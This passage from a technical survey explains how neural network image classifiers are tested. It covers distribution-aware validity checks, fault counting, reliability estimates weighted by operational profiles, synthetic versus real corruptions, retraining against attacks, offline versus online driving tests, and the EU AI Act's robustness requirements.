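Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built such a validator in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. For MNIST, they chose the threshold that best separated digits from pictures of clothes. They then checked the tests that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic generated for eight digit classifiers. DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic reasoning. The validator rejected 42% of the tests on average, including all of DeepConcolic's.

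The validator behind that figure can disagree with people, so the figure doesn't mean that 42% of the tests were useless. Riccio and Tonella applied the same validator to DeepXplore's MNIST inputs and also had people judge them. The validator rejected 65 of the 75 pictures that people recognised and accepted all 18 that they could not recognise. A faint grey background is enough to make an MNIST digit unusual, although people can still read it easily. DeepXplore's lighting changes also turned some digits almost completely white or black, and a nearly blank picture may be easy for a VAE to reconstruct.

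Riccio and Tonella report that this validator and a second one, SelfOracle, matched human judgements 78% of the time on average, which they call good agreement. But people recognised most of the inputs, so a validator that accepted everything would have averaged about 88%. On ImageNet, both validators accepted everything, including Sinvad's incoherent pictures, because the training photographs are so varied that a VAE learns to reconstruct almost any texture.

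Whether a test counts as valid also depends on the type of generative model. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, the new model rejected every DLFuzz test for MNIST. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of them for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. Neither type of model checks whether the label is still correct, so a 5 perturbed into a convincing 1 still passes as valid.

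#### What invalid tests do to coverage

Dola and colleagues found that coverage criteria do not distinguish accepted tests from rejected ones. In 72% of their comparisons, the rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones. A third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so this result was inevitable for them. Excluding these comparisons, the share is about 58%.

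In one small MNIST network, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests activated 36 of the 52 neurons, and adding 100 rejected tests raised the total to 42. Inputs outside the task can therefore raise coverage, and a fuzzer that keeps whatever raises coverage will keep them. This example doesn't show that rejected tests raise coverage more than accepted ones, since another 100 accepted tests might have raised it too.

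In *Distribution-aware testing*, Dola and colleagues built the check into the search by adding the VAE's weighted score for the input to DeepXplore's objective, so that each gradient step also moves the input towards the training data. From the same seeds, this produced 5.6 times as many accepted tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same VAE was used both to guide the search and to decide which tests to accept. Its results for DeepXplore's digits had differed greatly from people's judgements, so the new tests may not be any more recognisable.

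*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) argues that searching inside a generative model may change only features and miss pixel-level perturbations, because such models filter these out. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a two-level alternative, in which a generative model handles features and a measure of perceived image quality handles pixels. It adds that even distribution-aware testing cannot guarantee that a network is safe.

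#### Asking a person about the doubtful cases

Ghobari and colleagues combine automatic checks with human ones. Their tool, HiL-TV, compares each altered picture with its original using 13 measures, such as the similarity of edges and textures. A small classifier trained on some hand-labelled pairs then works through the rest:

1. It predicts whether each remaining pair is valid and accepts its own prediction if its confidence exceeds a threshold.
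2. When no confident predictions remain, a person labels a small random batch of the other pairs.
3. The classifier retrains on all the labels so far, and the process repeats until every pair has one.

On the power-line pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On a CIFAR-10 set, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% of the pairs to reach the same levels. These accuracy figures include the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct by definition. At 96% overall accuracy, the classifier was right on about 95% of the pairs it decided alone on the power-line pictures, and about 92% on CIFAR-10.

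### Avoiding places where the class should change

Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, use labelled data to estimate where the right answer might change. Their tool, MuL2, tests many seed inputs at once and draws a region of the same radius around each. Where the regions of two seeds with different labels overlap, the right answer is uncertain, so MuL2 does not report changed predictions there. It needs no access to the network beyond its predictions.

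Suppose the tester of the two-input network also has the seed (0.5, 0.6), correctly labelled B. At ε = 0.1, the squares around the two seeds overlap in a square with a quarter of the area of each. All the correct flips of the original seed lie in this overlap, so the rule removes them. It also removes two fifths of the real failures. With both removed, the tester reports 3 in 24 perturbations as failures instead of 8 in 24. If the nearest class-B seed were (0.4, 0.7) instead, the squares would touch only at a corner and the rule would remove nothing.

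In experiments on two MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, the rule removed few flips, since only between 1.8% and 3.6% of them lay in an overlap. The share is probably low because a random change to hundreds of pixels rarely moves a picture towards another particular picture. A gradient attack might enter these overlaps more often.

The rule is meant to catch changed labels and doesn't exclude pictures that people can't read. For CIFAR-10, this experiment used an L2 radius of 3,500, which on the 0-to-255 scale allows a typical change of about 63 levels in every colour value, eight times the usual L∞ budget. Downing and Bultan acknowledge that pictures stop being identifiable at some radius. So even if few flips fall in overlaps, the rest may not be genuine failures.

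### When invalid inputs still matter

Discarding every invalid input can also be a mistake. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel perturbations more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because they hardly ever occur naturally unless a camera malfunctions. An attacker, however, can produce them deliberately. In a security test, whether someone could submit an input matters much more than how similar it is to the training data.

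Invalid inputs also occur in normal use. A square-root program can report an error when given a negative number, but an animal classifier usually has no such option and names an animal even when the picture shows a car. Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the classifier to reject inputs unlike the training data. They would test the classifier only on inputs that belong to the task, but test the detector on a much wider range because it has to recognise inputs that don't belong.

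The oracle must then change too. If a snowstorm has turned a photograph white, the system should report that the equipment isn't visible. A system that still gives the seed's answer is guessing, but an ordinary perturbation test would pass it because the answer hasn't changed. A tester who discarded the picture as invalid would miss this failure.

### Counting failures and counting faults

Software engineers call a wrong output a *failure* and the defect that causes it a *fault*. One fault can cause many failures, as h3 does in the two-input network, so a tester can't tell how many faults there are from the number of failures alone.

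The simplest way to measure variety is to count the different pairs of right and wrong classes among the failures, as in the SUNTest experiments. Downing and Bultan call this number *fault coverage*. On a small MNIST network, where ten classes give 90 possible pairs, their tool found 10,798 failures in 56 pairs. On ImageNet, it found 1,310 failures in 132 pairs for ResNet-50 and 909 failures in 194 pairs for Inception-V3. Inception-V3 therefore had more variety despite fewer failures, although the two tests used different radii and image sizes.

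Fault coverage counts pairs of correct and wrong labels, not the faults that cause the errors. A single faulty neuron that adds to the score for "8" whenever a picture is bright could turn every other digit into an 8, which would fill nine pairs. Two unrelated faults that both turn 3s into 5s would fill only one.

*Clustering* is meant to group failures by cause. The tester converts each failing picture into a list of features, groups pictures with similar lists, and asks a person to work out what each group has in common. Riccio and Tonella describe a study by Attaoui and colleagues in which people who saw five pictures from a group did no worse at this than people who saw 10 to 15. Inspection is therefore quick, but the groups depend on the features. In the two-input network, the failing inputs (0.57, 0.53) and (0.99, 0.98) are far apart, and h3 is 0.10 for one and 0.97 for the other, so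 clustering by inputs or activations could easily separate them. Clustering by critical decision path would put them together.

Diversity measures have the same limitation. Some generators reward distance between test inputs or coverage of features such as the slant of a digit, which discourages near-copies and gives the tester a wider range of examples to inspect. But distant inputs can expose the same fault, and unrecognisable pictures can be very diverse. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores four generators separately on failures found, naturalness, diversity and speed. It reports trade-offs between these measures, and that the generators' performance changes considerably with the complexity of the dataset.

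Researchers can count faults directly only when they know what the faults are, as in mutation testing, where they insert the defects themselves. Riccio and Tonella cite evidence that generators guided by mutation testing expose more types of real fault than those guided by neuron coverage or prediction confidence. When a network's faults are unknown, the most convincing evidence that a group of failures has one cause is a single repair that corrects them all, along with similar failures that the tester didn't use to make the repair.

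## From test failures to reliability in use

A search targets inputs that fail, so its results are not a random sample of the inputs a system will receive, and the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. For example, 98% of the batch fuzzer's inputs for TinyImageNet counted as failures, but that doesn't mean the network gets 98% of photographs wrong.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure in use. It depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs the system receives. For example, if the two-input network's inputs spread evenly over the unit square, it fails on one twelfth of them (8.3%). If both inputs always lie between 0.9 and 1, it fails half the time, because it gets every point below the diagonal wrong in that region. If the two inputs always differ by more than a third, it never fails. A search could find the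 same failures in all three cases, because the network is the same.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) borrows two terms from software engineering for this difference. *Debug testing* looks for as many failing inputs as possible, while *operational testing* estimates how often a system will fail in a particular setting. Most of the methods for choosing perturbations are forms of debug testing.

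### Weighting failure rates by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to turn perturbation tests into an estimate of reliability:

1. Divide the input space into cells, each small enough for all its inputs to have the same right answer.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in cell i.
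3. Estimate λᵢ, the share of inputs in cell i that the network gets wrong, by testing random inputs from the cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results.

The probability that the network misclassifies the next input is then

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Op_mλ_m.

Suppose one weak cell fails at a rate of 5 in 24, the rate found earlier for the two-input network at ε = 0.1, and every other cell fails at 1 in 10,000. If 1% of use falls in the weak cell, the overall failure rate is 0.01 × 5/24 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.22%. If 10% of use falls there, it is about 2.1%. Even in the first case, the weak cell accounts for about 95% of all failures, so eliminating failures in every other cell would hardly improve reliability.

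Dong and colleagues tried the method on three artificial datasets of points in a unit square. One came from a challenge posed by Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company. For that dataset, they divided the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004.

| Data | Error on held-out points | Average failure rate of the cells | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
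| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

Weighting raised the estimate for the Siemens data because the errors lay near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

The first column is harder to reconcile with the last. Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If so, the error on held-out points is already an estimate of the failure rate in use, and it is up to ten times higher than their own estimate.

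Their upper limit for the Siemens data looks too low as well. They give the estimate as 0.4891% and its 97.5% upper limit as 0.4899%. The limit should be the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations, but the printed numbers match the estimate plus 1.96 times the variance. If the printed variance is correct, the limit should be about 0.9%. Alternatively, the column labelled variance may contain standard deviations.

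### Labels, cells and profiles

The way the method labels cells probably explains much of the gap between the estimates and the held-out errors. If a cell contains labelled data, the tester takes the right answer from those labels. Most cells are empty, though, so the tester runs the network on random inputs from each empty cell and treats the majority prediction as the right answer. If the network predicts the same wrong class throughout an empty cell, that class is treated as correct and the cell's estimated failure rate is zero.

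This would hide nearly all the failures of the two-input network. The network predicts B everywhere inside its wedge of errors, so the vote would label those cells B. Failures would show up only in cells that the network's decision boundary crosses. With 62,500 cells, an even profile and no labelled data, the estimate would be below 0.25%, although the true rate is 8.3%. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the gap is largest for the sparse data, which leave more cells empty, and smallest for the dense data. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote relies on a strong assumption in regions where a network performs very poorly, and they suggest paying people to label those regions.

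Cell size causes a different problem. To keep each cell within one class, Dong and colleagues make the cells smaller than the shortest distance they find between examples with different labels. More data can only reduce that distance, so an estimate from a limited sample tends to be too large. For the two-input network, no cell size is small enough, because the two classes meet along the diagonal.

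The weak cell in the calculation above is too large, since one eighth of it belongs to class B. If a tester found labelled examples of both classes there, the method's conservative rule would set the cell's failure rate to 1, raising the totals from 0.22% and 2.1% to 1.0% and 10%. A tester who had only the seed's label would also count correct B predictions as failures, getting totals of 0.34% and 3.3%.

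The profile is the hardest part to estimate for pictures, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each picture into a short list of numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate how common such pictures are from how closely the compressed examples crowd together. They then pick k examples at random, measure the failure rate λᵢ around each one, and calculate

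λ = (w₁λ₁ + … + w_kλ_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k),

where the weight wᵢ is the estimated density at example i.

This weighting appears to count the profile twice. If the data follow the profile, common kinds of picture already appear more often among the k examples, and the weights then increase their influence again. Suppose two regions are the same size, but one receives 10% of use and fails on 5 in 24 inputs, while the other receives 90% and fails on 1 in 10,000. A plain average over the examples gives the correct failure rate of 2.1%. The weighted formula gives the weaker region a share of about 1.2% instead of 10%, so the estimate drops to 0.26%. This may partly explain why the weighted estimates for MNIST were much lower than the unweighted ones.

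Training data often don't follow the profile, because developers collect similar numbers of examples from every class. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile while the system runs. Recording which inputs occur takes fairly little effort because it doesn't require labels. Dong and colleagues also assume that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, but real variation, such as a change in lighting, may follow a different pattern.

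### Labelling a sample of real inputs

A more direct approach is to collect inputs from the place where the system will work, label a random sample and count the errors. This requires neither cells nor perturbations, but labels can be very expensive. In an example from Li and colleagues, a hospital wants to test a network on its own scans, but confirming whether a growth is malignant may take a biopsy. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labelled inputs, even if the network gets every one right.

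Li and colleagues tried to get the same precision from fewer labels. One option is to sort the inputs by the network's confidence and label more of the doubtful ones. They put the 80% of inputs on which the network was most confident in one group and split the remaining 20% between two others. They used 20% of the labels on the first group and 40% on each of the others, then weighted each group's accuracy by its size.

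For networks trained on correctly labelled MNIST digits, the variance of the estimate was 20% to 38% of the variance under random sampling. For three networks trained on data in which two digits had swapped labels, such as 8 and 0, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times as high as under random sampling.

A short calculation shows why. If errors are equally common in all three groups, the variance relative to random sampling is

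0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25.

The results are close to what we would expect if a network's confidence were unrelated to its errors. The method therefore fails when a network is confidently wrong, which is when a tester most needs an accurate estimate.

Their preferred method divides the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections and looks for a sample that fills those sections in the same proportions as the full set of unlabelled inputs. It starts with 30 random inputs, then repeatedly draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's proportions closest to those of the full set. People label the final sample, and the share of correct predictions is the estimate.

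Unlike k-multisection coverage, which values all sections equally, this method takes many tests from common sections and few from rare ones.

Over 20 experiments with digits, driving scenes and ImageNet photographs, the variance averaged about half that of random sampling, so the method needs about half as many labels. It also worked for the networks trained on swapped labels. The saving was smallest, about 30%, for the most accurate network (98.7%), so the method helps least with very reliable systems, which need the most labels. The "operational" inputs were ordinary test sets, some artificially darkened, covered or reduced in resolution, so the method wasn't tested on data from a system in service.

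### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes

Testers often use synthetic corruptions because they have no data from the field. These corruptions are a useful substitute only if networks that resist them also perform better under natural changes.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks on natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test set. Almost every network is less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original set, and a network's accuracy on the original set predicts its accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

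To allow for accuracy, as the relative score for ImageNet-C also does, they fitted a curve β to the results of 78 ordinary networks. It gives the accuracy to expect on the new set from a network with a given accuracy on the original. A network's *effective robustness* is the difference between its actual and expected accuracy:

ρ = (accuracy on the new set) − β(accuracy on the original set).

If ordinary networks that score 80% on the original set usually score 69% on the new one, a network that scores 80% on the original and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 2 percentage points.

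Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness to synthetic corruptions and to PGD attacks, and compared each with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation between networks, and −0.05 for attacks. Measurement error may partly explain why the correlations are weak, since even the outliers they single out were only one or two points above the curve. Such small differences also mean that none of the training methods had helped much on these photographs.

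Training against attacks did help with one kind of natural change, the small differences between neighbouring video frames. On two video datasets, networks trained this way averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they still did worse on the difficult frames than comparable networks without this training, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points. Training on much larger datasets helped more consistently, but only slightly. In the best case, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

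Later work is more favourable to synthetic tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on artificially corrupted pictures with scores on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
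|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The results of Agnihotri and colleagues support using synthetic corruptions to pick the best of several networks, but not their broader conclusion that these corruptions are a reliable substitute for photographs of real conditions. They compare raw scores, so a network that is simply better at the task will do well on both tests, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the two error rates are similar, so it can't supply a failure rate for real snow. Synthetic frost was a better guide to real fog than synthetic fog was, so a test named after a real condition isn't necessarily the best guide to it.

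Synthetic changes sometimes help in training. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing synthetic changes, reports that a ResNet-50 retrained on equal parts synthetic and ordinary pictures did better on a real dataset of changed pictures, with no significant loss on ordinary ones. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyzes theoretically the case where a misleading feature, such as a background, accompanies a class in most of the training data but not in use. Adversarial perturbations can make a network more or less robust to that change, depending on how strongly the misleading feature is linked to the class and how well the features separate the classes.

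### Whether retraining helps beyond the perturbations used

*TWINFUZZ*, a 2026 paper by Dai, Mo and colleagues, separately measures two effects of retraining on failures. *Training-specific robustness* is accuracy against the attack that supplied the retraining examples, and *generalised robustness* is accuracy against a different attack.

Their tool, TwinFuzz, uses two networks, one already trained to resist attacks and one more vulnerable. It works as follows:

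1. Attack some ordinary inputs with an existing method.
2. Keep the attacked inputs for which both networks predict the same class. The vulnerable network is usually wrong on these, so agreement suggests that the resistant one is wrong too.
3. Discard pictures that no longer look enough like the originals.
4. Alter the rest along a gradient that raises the loss, the uncertainty of the prediction and RobOT's first-order loss.
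5. Retrain the resistant network on the results.

The table shows the average accuracy of 11 networks on pictures altered by three attacks. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, BIM takes repeated gradient steps, and MIM adds momentum to those steps.

| Attack used in the final test | Before retraining | RobOT, same attack | RobOT, different attack | TwinFuzz, same attack | TwinFuzz, different attack |
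|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 28.6% | 46.9% | 36.2% | 65.8% | 53.6% |
| BIM | 48.1% | 54.8% | 47.7% | 66.3% | 60.7% |
| MIM | 45.5% | 53.5% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 59.8% |

About two thirds of TwinFuzz's improvement carried over to a different attack. Less than half of RobOT's improvement carried over to DeepFool, and almost none to BIM or MIM. A tester who measured only training-specific robustness would have greatly overestimated the general benefit of RobOT's tests.

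All three attacks use gradients, and MIM is a close variant of BIM, so success against a "different" attack is weak evidence of protection against rain or a dirty lens. Dai and colleagues also tested a larger change by training networks on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then attacking paintings of the same kinds of object. Retraining with TwinFuzz improved accuracy by only 0.4 to 3.7 points. The results table gives no margins of error, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

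The retrained networks were also 0.05 to 1.6 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the original networks, which had not been trained against attacks. Whether retraining improves reliability depends on the operational profile. If it lowers accuracy by 1.6 points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 20 points on attacked ones, it reduces the total number of failures only when attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs in use.

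Dong and colleagues found that training networks against attacks lowered their estimated failure rates on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and pictures from a simulated underwater vehicle. For a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, however, it cut average precision, a measure of ordinary detection performance, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss this large may make the robot less reliable.

### From a wrong output to a system failure

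How much a network's error matters depends on how the whole system responds to it. Mistaking a red light for green is more dangerous for a car than the reverse, which only makes it stop. Dong and colleagues therefore drew a *fault tree* for the underwater vehicle, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine into an accident. One branch leads from a misclassified object to a loss of safe distance.

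A network's failure rate can look much less serious in a fault tree. Suppose the network misses an obstacle 2.1% of the time and a separate sensor misses it 1% of the time. If the vehicle hits the obstacle only when both miss it, and the misses are independent, the risk of a collision is 0.021% per obstacle. The risk is higher if murky water affects both the network and the sensor, because their failures are then no longer independent.

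Errors can also add up. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 randomly generated driving scenarios. In *offline testing*, each network received a fixed series of pictures and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In *online testing*, the network steered a simulated car, so each steering command affected the next picture. The network passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

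| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 4 | 9 |
| Passed offline, failed online | 22 | 17 |
| Failed offline, passed online | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both | 24 | 24 |

Autumn and Chauffeur each passed 26 scenarios offline, but Autumn then failed 22 of these online and Chauffeur failed 17. In one scenario, the steering error was below one degree on every picture, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car that heads one degree off course drifts about 1.7 metres sideways over 100 metres. That drift never happens in offline testing, because the next picture always comes from a car in the right place.

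Ul Haq and colleagues stress that large offline errors always led to failures online. For Autumn, this is weak evidence of a connection, because it failed 46 of the 50 scenarios online. If the two tests were unrelated, all four of its online passes would fall among its offline passes about 6% of the time. For Chauffeur, the equivalent probability is about 0.1%, which is much stronger evidence. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the study, again found that offline tests missed many safety violations.

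These results don't give a failure rate for real roads either, because the scenarios were random combinations of roads, weather and traffic, not a sample of actual driving. Simulated pictures may also be harder for a network than real ones. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated scenes to real recordings, Chauffeur's average error differed by more than 2.5 degrees in 31.5% of cases, and it was always larger in the simulator. The real recordings were all sunny, so the comparison doesn't cover the simulator's rain, snow and fog. Similarly, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), a study that drove both simulated and physical cars, reports that the simulated cars were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

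### Robustness as a legal requirement

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers both accidental and deliberate perturbations. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also have safeguards against adversarial examples. The article sets no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or maximum failure rate, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
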